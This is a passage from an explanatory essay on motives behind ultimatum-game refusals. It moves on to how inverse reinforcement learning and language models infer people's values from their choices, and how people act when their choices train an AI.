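U = (1 − κ) · m − α · max(n − m, 0) − β · max(m − n, 0) + κ · m*

Here m is the person's own money and n is the other player's. The term m* is what the person would earn if the other player followed the same strategy, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to m*. The idea comes from Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everybody to follow.

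A strategy here is an offer to make as proposer and a lowest acceptable offer as responder, and people choose both before they know their role. Someone who would offer $2 but refuse anything below $4 could never reach a deal with a copy of themselves, so their m* is zero. The moral term thus discourages people from making offers they would refuse.

If each dollar counts equally and the person's own offer is at least as high as their threshold, they refuse any share s of the sum for which

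s < α / (1 − κ + 2α)

With κ at zero, this is the earlier Fehr–Schmidt threshold. With α at zero, the threshold is zero for any κ below 1, so morality alone never leads anyone to refuse. But it makes an existing dislike of being behind count for more, because people with a higher κ put less weight on their own money. For example, someone with an α of 0.2 and no moral concern refuses only offers below 14% of the sum and takes the $2. If the same person has a κ of 0.5, the threshold rises to 22% and they refuse the $2.

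Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that spite drives refusals and morality amplifies it. But the parameter they call spite, α, could just as well be inequity aversion. They also leave out reciprocity, because it makes no prediction about the dictator game. That leaves α as the only thing in the model that could make anyone turn down money, so the proof can't show that spite matters more than reciprocity.

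Their estimates include β, which makes the estimates more informative about spite. They used choices that 96 people, mostly students, had made for van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) in prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and mini-ultimatum games, and sorted these people into three types. The last two columns show what the model predicts each type would do in games these people had not played.

| Share of people | α | β | κ | Predicted gift as dictator | Predicted to refuse offers below |
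|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1.4% |
| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | 0% |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3.1% |

The largest group enjoys being ahead about as much as it dislikes being behind, which indicates spite. The 29% group dislikes both, as inequity-averse people do. These groups resemble, respectively, the refusers in Spain who gave nothing and those who gave half. But the estimate of α for the 29% group is too imprecise to rule out zero, so these data are only weak evidence that its members would refuse anything.

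The model predicts that all three types would accept $2 out of $10, and that even the spiteful group would accept anything above 31 cents. Brañas-Garza and colleagues' participants, however, demanded a third of the sum on average. Because of this gap, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat the exercise as qualitative. They point out that 81% of van Leeuwen and Alger's participants accepted a split as unequal as 85–15, and that people act more generously when they don't yet know their role.

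The predicted thresholds also depend on how the model values money. It assumes that the first few cents are worth far more to a person than later ones, which makes small offers hard to refuse. With the same α and κ, the linear formula gives thresholds of 13% and 20% instead of 1.4% and 3.1%. These aren't better predictions, because α and κ were estimated under the original assumption, but they show that the exact thresholds deserve little confidence.

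### What would settle more

No single motive can account for all these results. Spite can't explain giving away half of €20, reciprocity can't explain refusals when the proposer had no choice, and reputation can't explain why students alone in a cubicle left money behind. The mix of motives also changes with the situation, since being watched nearly doubled refusals in Hefei.

How common each motive is remains unclear. At most about one in six strict refusers in the Spanish samples was spiteful by the dictator test, compared with 45% of refusers in Tokyo by the third-party test. Some of that difference may be real, but much of it probably comes from what each test counts as spite.

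It is also unclear whether a person's motive is stable, because these experiments mostly observed each person once. Someone may refuse out of reciprocity one week and to save face the next. In Blanco and colleagues' study of students, a preference measured in one game was sometimes a poor predictor of choices in another.

A better experiment would vary how much the proposer keeps after a refusal. Güth and Kocher point out that the ultimatum and impunity games are the two ends of this range, so researchers can use the same instructions and change only the numbers. The table shows when a responder would refuse $2 out of $10 at four points in the range, according to the models from earlier sections.

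| The proposer keeps after a refusal | Inequity aversion | Spite | Negative reciprocity | Anger that ignores consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | α above 1/3 | σ above 1/4 | ρ above 1/24 | Refuses |
| $4 | α above 1 | σ above 1/2 | ρ above 1/12 | Refuses |
| $6 | Never refuses | σ above 1 | ρ above 1/6 | Refuses |
| $8 | Never refuses | Never refuses | Never refuses | Refuses |

In the $6 case, refusing costs each player $2, so the proposer is $6 ahead either way and an inequity-averse responder gains nothing by refusing. A spiteful responder would refuse only if taking a dollar from the proposer mattered more to them than keeping a dollar themselves. A responder reacting to an unkind offer might still refuse. If they accept the same split when a coin toss produces it, they probably refused the offer because it was unkind.

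Each participant should also make the costless choice between $5 and $8 for a stranger, to separate spite from inequity aversion. The proposers should be real and, as in Buskens and colleagues' design, should not know how much they would keep. Participants should answer under untraceable code numbers. Some offers should be even splits, to identify people who refuse almost anything. Repeating the experiment with the same people a few weeks later would show whether each person's pattern of answers stays the same.

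Such an experiment would need many participants. If a third of them refuse the $2 in the ordinary ultimatum game and 15% of those refusers are spiteful, 1,000 people would include only about 50 spiteful refusers.

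## What behaviour alone can show about a person's values

An observer can rarely put someone through a series of specially designed games, so a system that tries to learn what a person wants often has only a few of their choices to work from. Computer scientists call this task reward inference. In its standard form, inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for a reward function (a score for each possible outcome) that would explain what the person did.

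The algorithm has to assume some link between what people want and what they do. Without one, refusing the $2 would be compatible with any wants.

### From choices to probabilities

One possible link is that people always choose what they value most. But a single slip would then lead the algorithm to rule out the truth, so most researchers assume only that people choose better options more often. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use the usual version of this idea, the Boltzmann model. It gives the probability that a person chooses option c as

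P(c) = exp(λ · U(c)) / Σ exp(λ · U(c′))

where U is the value of an option to the person and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The parameter λ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (Most papers call it β, which in the Fehr–Schmidt model stands for the dislike of being ahead.) If λ is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option.

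An inequity-averse responder assigns a value of zero to refusing the $2 and 2 − 6α to accepting it. With a λ of 1, someone who cares only about money (α = 0) refuses 12% of the time, someone with an α of 1/3 refuses half the time, and someone with an α of 1/2 refuses 73% of the time.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists have long used the same formula, which they call the logit model. They assume that people always choose what is best for them at that moment, and that their choices only look random because the observer can't see everything that affects them. Many computer scientists instead treat the randomness as error. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so if a responder who usually refuses $2 accepts it once, we can't tell from the formula whether they made a mistake or had a good reason.

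The formula predicts a person's choices from their wants, and an observer can use Bayes' rule to infer the wants from the choices. The observer gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that explanation, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose four motives could explain a person's refusals, and an observer starts by giving each a probability of 1/4. The person refuses an offer of $2 out of $10 three times. The first time, a proposer chooses the split. The second time, a lottery sets it. The third time, the proposer keeps the $8 even if the person refuses, and nobody will learn of the refusal. The numbers in the table are invented.

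| | Fairness | Reciprocity | Anger | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of refusing the proposer's offer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Probability after the first refusal** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of refusing the lottery's split | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Probability after the second refusal** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
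| Chance of refusing in the private impunity game | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| **Probability after the third refusal** | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

The observer learns nothing about the motive from the first refusal, because all four motives made it equally likely. The second refusal doubles the probability that the motive is fairness, since a fair-minded person objects to the split no matter who chose it. The third is very unlikely unless the person is angry, so the probability of anger rises to 0.77.

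The chances for fairness are roughly what the Fehr–Schmidt model gives with α = 1/3 and λ = 1.1. The 0.4 chance that an angry person refuses in the private game is harder to justify, because laboratory results conflict. In some experiments, people refused privately in about a third of cases, but Buskens and colleagues found that they did so in only 6.5%. If the chance were 0.07, fairness would still be the most likely motive after the third refusal, at 45% against 38% for anger.

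The answer also depends on which explanations the observer has thought of. If the observer also listed unwillingness to accept an inferior position, and gave it the same chances as anger, each would end up with a 44% probability.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the same motive produced all three refusals. If people's motives change from week to week, the second and third refusals are weak evidence of the motive behind the first.

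### What well-chosen situations can settle

The lottery and the private game were informative because the motives would lead to different choices in them. Amin and Singh (2016) study how much an observer can learn by choosing situations in this way in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish two reasons why behaviour may fail to identify a reward function.

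Representational unidentifiability comes from the way we write values down as scores. Doubling every score, or adding 5 to each, changes no choice by someone who always picks the best option. Any behaviour is also compatible with the person being indifferent to everything. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it rarely matters for predicting one person's choices. It matters more for comparing people, because we can't tell from the scores whether a fair split means more to one person than to another.

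Experimental unidentifiability arises when two people with different values behave alike in the situations observed. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a location x. It might care only about x, or it might also like another location, y, that lies on the way. Moving the walls reveals that it also likes y, because it goes there when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4.

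Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design any situation needs few of them. The observer first offers choices between pairs of outcomes, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and worst. The observer then asks the person to choose between each remaining outcome and a gamble between those two. If the person prefers the outcome to a gamble with a 50% chance of the best, the observer raises the chance to 75%, and so on, halving the range of possible values each time. Ten halvings locate the outcome's value to within a thousandth of the distance between worst and best. The observer can test many outcomes at once, so the number of situations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

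A second situation can distinguish people who behave the same way in the first. Two responders could each refuse $2 73% of the time, one with an α of 1/2 and a λ of 1, and the other with an α of 2/3 and a λ of 1/2. The second minds inequality more but chooses less reliably. An offer of $3 would separate them, because the first would refuse it 27% of the time and the second 46%.

Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the person always chooses what is best for them, and that changing the situation doesn't change their values. To keep the second assumption in the ultimatum game, the observer has to count "$2 from a proposer" and "$2 from a lottery" as different outcomes, because people may care whether a proposer or a lottery set the split. If the observer counted them as the same, the person's values would seem to change between games.

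Most observers can't design the situation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what unlimited data from a single environment would reveal. If the person follows the Boltzmann model, the data identify how they rank every possible way of behaving in that environment. If the person always chooses perfectly, the data generally identify only the best way of behaving, not how the others compare. Mistakes therefore help the observer, because people make them more often when the options are close in value.

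What we learn about a person's values from their behaviour may not carry over to a new environment. Suppose a tenant sues a landlord with a 50% chance of winning, although settling would be worth 4 to them. Suing must then be worth more than 4 on average. The tenant may value a win at 10 and a loss at 0. Or they may value a win at 0 and a loss at 10, perhaps because they want a public grievance. Suing is worth 5 on average to either tenant, so both would sue. If a new law raises the chance of winning to 90%, suing becomes worth 9 to the first tenant and 1 to the second, who should now settle.

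Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the change in the environment. Some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are always as far apart as possible in the new environment, measured by how badly a system could do by following the wrong one. This is a worst-case result. Few tenants want to lose, and an observer who assumes this can ignore the second explanation. But that assumption comes from the observer's knowledge of people in general, not from anything this tenant did.

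### Values and errors

So far, we have assumed that the person acts on their values, with at most some random mistakes. But real mistakes are often systematic. People overestimate their chances, act in the heat of the moment and give too much weight to the present. An observer then has to infer both what the person wants and what mistakes they make in pursuing it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that no amount of behaviour can separate a person's values from their biases without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour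 whatever the reward function is.

For example, all of these would fit everything a responder ever does:

- They dislike unequal splits and choose sensibly.
- They love unequal splits and always do the opposite of what would serve them.
- They want nothing, and refuse low offers by reflex.
- They want only to do whatever they in fact do, and succeed every time.

More data would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including every game an experimenter could invent. The problem therefore remains even after the observer has learned everything that Amin and Singh's method can show.

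The last three explanations look absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the program for the reflex explanation contains almost nothing else. The program for a sensible explanation must also specify where the person goes wrong and by how much, so it is probably longer, and a preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanation.

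Behaviour alone also can't rule out an account that gets the person's values exactly backwards. If you put a minus sign in front of both the correct planner and the correct reward function, the person is now described as wanting the opposite of what they really want and pursuing it in reverse, which leads to the same behaviour. The program for this account is hardly longer than the program for the correct one, so simplicity gives little reason to choose between them.

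The claim that sensible explanations are longer is less firm than the point about minus signs. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. They also argue for their claim without proving it. The point about minus signs depends much less on the choice of language, since any ordinary language can express a minus sign briefly.

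It is implausible that responders love unequal splits and choose the opposite of what they want. It is harder to decide between two plausible explanations. After seeing the three refusals in the table, the observer thinks the person was probably angry. The person may have wanted the money and lost their temper, in which case the refusals were errors. Or they may care about not putting up with unequal offers, and anger is how they act on that value. Both explanations can predict the same choices in every future game.

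Making a person wait until they are calm would not settle whether their angry choice reflected their values, since no behaviour can prove that calm choices reflect values better than angry ones. If we define a value as something a person would stand by on reflection, we assume this without proof.

Opposite aims can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Looking inside her might help us tell which. If Alice were a computer program, we might learn which calculation she was making by reading the code, but only if the variable called "probability of winning" really represented that probability, and the corresponding parts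 of a human brain have no labels.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Some assumptions are unavoidable, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports a discouraging result and an encouraging one.

When people choose from a continuous range, such as any possible sum of money, their behaviour alone cannot guarantee that an observer will infer their values even roughly correctly. Given any assumed model and any record of choices, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose values the algorithm infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They change the person's behaviour only at the exact choices in the record. For example, a responder asked for the lowest offer they will take might have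 an odd attraction to $3.17, the figure the observer happened to record. Hong and colleagues think such coincidences are unlikely in practice.

The encouraging answer is that under certain conditions the average squared error is at most

(2/c) × (difference between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions)

The difference is an average over the situations the person meets, and c measures how precisely the choices identify one set of values. Halving the difference halves the limit on the error, so better models of people lead to better inferences. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly requires that when a person comes to value something more, they don't become less likely to choose it. The ultimatum game fits this idea, since a higher α always makes refusing a low offer more likely. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. But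 in their simulations, and in tests with people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred values.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between the parameters of two reward functions, although functions with similar parameters can lead to very different behaviour. They also find strong log-concavity obscure and point out that nobody has shown that it usually holds.

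Their own results show that an observer who uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong λ still learns how the person ranks the available ways of behaving. With any other error in the model, the observer can get this ranking wrong. Learning only which behaviour is best is easier, because it is enough that the person chooses the best one more often than any other.

Even this weaker condition can fail when a person is angry. Suppose a responder would, on reflection, rather have the $2, but loses their temper and refuses 60% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the more frequent choice is the more valued one, so an observer who uses it will conclude that the person prefers to refuse. Observing a thousand more choices with the same refusal rate would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

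Skalse and Abate also prove that even a tiny error about how much the person cares about the future can lead to a large error in the inferred values. This is again a worst case, but a simple example shows how the mistake arises. Suppose a responder cares only about money, and refusing $2 once will raise all their later offers from $2 to $4. If each game counts 60% as much as the one before, the later gains are worth $3 today, which is more than the $2 given up, so the responder refuses. An observer who thinks each game counts only 40% as much will value those gains at $1.33, which is less than $2, and will wrongly infer that the responder has a dislike of unfairness worth at least 67 cents.

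Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, then tried to infer what these people wanted. When the algorithm assumed a biased person made only random mistakes, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its starting probabilities.

When the algorithm knew the bias, however, it often learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In one example, a rational driver merges into traffic the same way whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so their behaviour shows which they prefer. Temper may have a similar effect. In a private impunity game, a self-controlled responder takes the $2 whether or not they resent the offer, while a hot-tempered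 one may leave the money only if they resent it. Chan and colleagues also found that knowing the type of bias helped even when the algorithm misjudged its strength.

### When the observer is wrong about the options

Observers can misread a person's values if they are wrong about the options the person was choosing between, even if they otherwise understand the person perfectly. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shelf also holds a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

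The refused $2 can lead to a much worse mistake. Suppose the observer considers two explanations equally likely. Either the responder is inequity-averse, with an α of 1/2, or they are extremely spiteful and mind each dollar the proposer gets twice as much as they value a dollar of their own. The responder could choose only between $2 for themselves with $8 for the proposer, and nothing for either, but the observer wrongly believes the offer was an even split. The table shows what the Boltzmann model gives with a λ of 1.

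| Options the observer believes the responder had | Chance that a fair-minded person refuses | Chance that a spiteful person refuses | Probability of spite after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2–$8 or nothing for either (correct) | 73% | almost 100% | 58% |
| $5–$5 or nothing for either (wrong) | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

An observer who is right about the responder's options can hardly tell from the refusal which explanation is true, but one who is wrong about them becomes almost certain that a fair-minded person wants others to have nothing. The refusal would not reveal the error, because refusing was possible under either set of options. If the responder had accepted the $2, the observer would have seen a choice they had thought impossible.

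This example has the features that Freedman and colleagues identify as the most dangerous. The best option on the observer's list was never available to the person, and the list omits an option that was. The person's choice can then be the worst on the list, which leads the observer to infer the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot learning from a person's routes across a grid with lava on it, and tested different kinds of error about which options the person had. They measured how much worse the robot did, by the person's own standards, than it would have done with the correct set of options. In the most dangerous kind of case, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's set included all the real options plus a better one that the person didn't have, the average loss was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6. The median loss was zero for every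 kind of error, so most errors did no harm, though a few did a great deal.

If the real and assumed lists of options both include the best option, and one list contains all of the other, assuming too many options helps on average by as much as assuming too few hurts. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that people had more options. This advice would only partly protect the responder. If the observer added the $2–$8 split to the list but kept the imaginary even split, refusing would no longer be the worst option for a fair-minded person, but it would still look like a rejection of $5 for each.

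### Shared assumptions and richer evidence

People misread each other too, but they don't usually conclude that a friend wants the opposite of everything the friend pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann find this hopeful, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Since behaviour alone can't justify those judgements, people must share some assumptions about what humans tend to value and how they go wrong. A system with the same assumptions could make the same judgements.

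It is less clear how widely people share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and evidence that the order of questions can change people's views of their own values. In the ultimatum game, an observer from a place where low offers are normal might see refusing $2 as a loss of temper, while a Kenyan farmer might see it as ordinary self-respect. A system that learned its assumptions from one of them would misjudge people who think like the other.

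Optimists can also point out that observers have evidence besides choices. Freedman and colleagues list comparisons, corrections and ordinary language among the things a system can learn from. Suppose the responder says, "I'd have taken it from a lottery." Again using invented numbers, suppose someone moved by reciprocity would say this 60% of the time, someone angry 20%, someone protecting a reputation 20%, and someone who dislikes unequal splits 10%. The refusal left the probability of each motive unchanged at 1/4, but the remark raises the probability of reciprocity to about 55%.

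Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to speech, because talking is behaviour. A person who always said the opposite of what they wanted could say exactly the same things as a sincere person. To learn people's values from what they say, an observer has to assume that they mostly mean it and have some idea of why they act. This assumption is much easier to accept than a complete model of human error, although people sometimes invent reasons for their actions afterwards.

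Reward inference also works well in some practical settings. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million trips to learn which routes Google Maps users prefer, and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. For choosing a route, it hardly matters whether someone avoids a road because they dislike it or because they wrongly believe it is slow, but the difference would matter if the system were deciding whether to correct the belief. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

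Many reward functions can fit the same record of behaviour, because an observer can shift some of the reward for an outcome to the steps that lead up to it without changing the predicted behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) picks out one of these functions by explicitly assuming that it meets an extra condition. That condition comes from the observer, not the behaviour, and it can't show whether a choice was an error.

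Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who are still finding out what they like. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best by assuming it is the one the person chose last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that option is. A responder who gradually settles on refusing $2 may value refusing at $2.01 or at $20. The observer can learn more if the person keeps making mistakes in the way the Boltzmann model describes, because how often they choose each option then shows how much they value it.

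*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to the problem of values and errors. It describes a user who repeatedly chooses between slot machines while an observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose the user notices every win but mistakes 40% of losses for wins. A machine that pays out half the time will seem to pay out 70% of the time, so the user will behave exactly like someone who sees every result correctly and whose machine does pay out 70% of the time. The paper proves that an observer cannot tell these two people apart, however many choices they see.

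Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making a machine the user already believes in lose many times in a row. A user with confirmation bias is more likely to overlook each loss and, if confident enough, will probably keep playing. An unbiased user will give up on the machine. The researchers calculate how many losses the observer needs for a given level of certainty.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Biechy and colleagues assume that the user wants to win and that any bias takes a known form. Under those assumptions, the right intervention can reveal some errors that would otherwise look like preferences, but not all of them. For example, a user who overlooks some wins but never misses a loss will react to a run of losses just as an unbiased user would, so the same test wouldn't reveal the bias.

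## How AI systems read choices, and how people act when an AI learns from them

Reward inference starts from an explicit formula for how people choose, which anyone can inspect and criticise. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no such formula. It will readily explain why someone turned down an offer of $2 out of $10, but its assumptions about people come from its training text, and researchers can discover them only by testing it.

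People also respond to being observed. Some know that an AI is learning from their choices, and some of the offers they get now come from an AI. Either could affect whether they refuse the $2.

### Predicting choices and inferring preferences

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested language models on predicting people's choices and on inferring preferences from them. The prediction test used nearly 10,000 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. Five models from 2024 reasoned step by step and then predicted what a person would choose. The table shows how closely the predictions matched the gamble with the higher expected value (average payout) and how closely they matched people's actual choices.

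| Model | Correlation with higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. GPT-4o's predictions followed the expected-value rule much more closely than Llama 3 70B's did, but they matched people's choices no better. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people do.

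Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 comes from the answer format. The model gave one answer per problem, whereas the human figure uses the share of people who chose each gamble, and people rarely all agree. But the correlation fell only slightly when the models predicted shares instead.

The word "rational" in the title can also mislead. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $12 gives up a dollar on average, but this is no mistake if they dislike risk. The test shows only that the models overestimated how strongly people pursue higher average winnings, which is different from how well people pursue what they want. The gambles also affected nobody else, so the results don't show whether the same models would expect a responder to take the $2.

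Liu and colleagues tested how language models infer preferences from choices by adapting an experiment by Jern and colleagues. In the original, people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Choosing one candy over two others suggests a strong liking for it, but choosing one electric shock over two others suggests very little, since almost anyone would rather have one shock than two. The language models compared the same choices in pairs. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks.

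### Why agreeing with people is not enough

The correlation of 0.97 measures how closely the language model agrees with human observers, not how accurately it identifies what the chooser liked. The human rankings for candies had a correlation of 0.98 with a calculation that uses the Boltzmann model and Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices, so people interpret each other's choices as if the chooser were fairly reliable. If the chooser is not, human observers and the language model will make the same mistake and still agree.

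Suppose ten people watch a responder refuse $2, and nine of them conclude that the responder cares about fairness. The responder actually refused because they misread the rules and expected a better offer in a second round. A language model that also answers "fairness" is wrong, even though it agrees with 90% of the human observers.

Agreement still has some value, because every observer has to assume something about how people make mistakes, and shared assumptions are a sensible starting point. But human approval won't correct an error that humans share. Liu and colleagues suspect that training a model on people's ratings of its answers may move it towards what people expect rather than what they do.

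### What newer models learn from choices

Newer models can learn something about an individual from a record of choices, at least when the individual is simulated. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and versions of Gemini and Claude the past choices of simulated customers who had divided a budget between two investments, only one of which would pay out. The models then recommended how each customer should divide new budgets.

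Two traits, ordinary risk aversion and disappointment aversion, determined what a customer wanted. A disappointment-averse customer gave extra weight to the worse outcome, for example 60% when both outcomes were equally likely.

Recommendations generally improved as the record grew, up to 125 choices. Without a record, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximised the expected return, the rule that the 2024 models had wrongly attributed to people. With a record, it learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion. Gemini did best with strongly disappointment-averse customers, and Claude did well with the widest range of customers.

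Both traits make a customer spread the money more evenly, so a system can get many recommendations right while misjudging why the customer is cautious. Similarly, an observer can predict a responder's refusals without knowing whether they come from spite or inequity aversion. The simulated customers also never made mistakes, which made the test easier than real life in that respect.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and errors together, but for language models rather than people. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games with a scripted partner. In one they could pay into a common pot, in another they could pay to prevent a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource.

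The method estimates how much weight each player gives to their own money, their partner's money, the gap between the two amounts, and the environment. It also allows for short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last move, and random mistakes. For example, a player might contribute little because they are indifferent to their partner or because they look only one round ahead.

This method predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning, and estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Estimates from 15 simpler choice tasks, including Kerschbamer's test, did not consistently predict choices in the games. In the simpler tasks, the models chose as if the partner's money mattered about as much as their own, but in the games they chose as if it hardly mattered. The students in Blanco and colleagues' study were similarly hard to predict from one game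 to another.

To check the estimates against a known answer, Abels and colleagues also told the models what to care about. Across the three games, the estimates correlated with the instructions at 0.87 to 0.92. But when the models were told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in the shared-loss game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Either the models followed the instruction less closely in the shared-resource game, or the method attributed some of their restraint to another aim. Choices in that game are hard to interpret because holding back can protect a player's own earnings as well as the resource.

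Other recent studies look at language models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models came closer to maximising expected value when they reasoned before answering, although most of its detailed results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. The average model chose the premium product more than twice as often when the wording suggested a treat as when it suggested a routine purchase. People's choices shift in the same direction. According to one theory of human choice, this is because people care less about price and more about quality when they think of a purchase as a treat. Among the ten models for which Sun and colleagues could measure these changes, only 26% of the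 combinations of model and wording showed both. A model can therefore choose as people do without weighing price and quality as people are thought to, so its choices are weak evidence that it understands human motives.

None of these newer studies repeats Liu and colleagues' comparison with thousands of human choices, so they can't show whether 2026 models still predict that people will maximise their average winnings.

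### When people know that an AI is learning

Even a perfect interpreter would be misled if people behaved differently while an AI was learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found such a difference in five experiments where people answered ultimatum offers from other people or from an AI. Participants who knew that their answers would train an AI proposer acted to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit themselves. The change in their behaviour persisted when they later played again and were told that their answers would no longer train an AI.

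*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the procedure in detail. In its first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. About half were training an AI, and a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this. They refused offers of $1 to $3 more often than the other participants did, but the two groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6.

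These people expected to face the AI they had trained when they returned for a later session with larger bonuses, so they could have refused unfair offers in order to earn more later. In a second experiment, one group trained an AI that only other people would face. That group also refused unfair offers more often, which self-interest does not explain.

But the sacrifice was small, because participants received only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. Refusing $2 cost them ten cents if that round was chosen, and less than half a cent on average. People might not pay several dollars to teach an AI the same thing.

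The webcam picture also makes the first experiment harder to interpret, because only the people training the AI saw it. Some of the extra refusals may have come from feeling watched, as they did among the students in Hefei. Showing the picture to people whose answers trained nothing would help test this.

In the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said that the researchers had not asked participants about their motives. He said the experiment might simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without them really thinking about the consequences.

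In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) investigated this possibility by having people train an AI responder instead. In a later session, the AI would answer proposals from the same people or from others. Someone trying to maximize their own earnings should now accept low offers, to teach the AI to accept them too.

If a participant takes $2 now and the AI learns to do the same, the participant can later offer it $2 and keep $8, for a total of $10. If the participant refuses and the AI learns to insist on half, they get nothing now and $5 later, which is $5 less over the two sessions. In three experiments, people training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that the participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

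The result is good evidence against calculated self-interest but weaker evidence of intuition, because people can also deliberate about what is fair. Someone might decide after careful thought that an AI should not accept insulting offers, and refuse the $2 for that reason.

### A distorted record or a deliberate lesson

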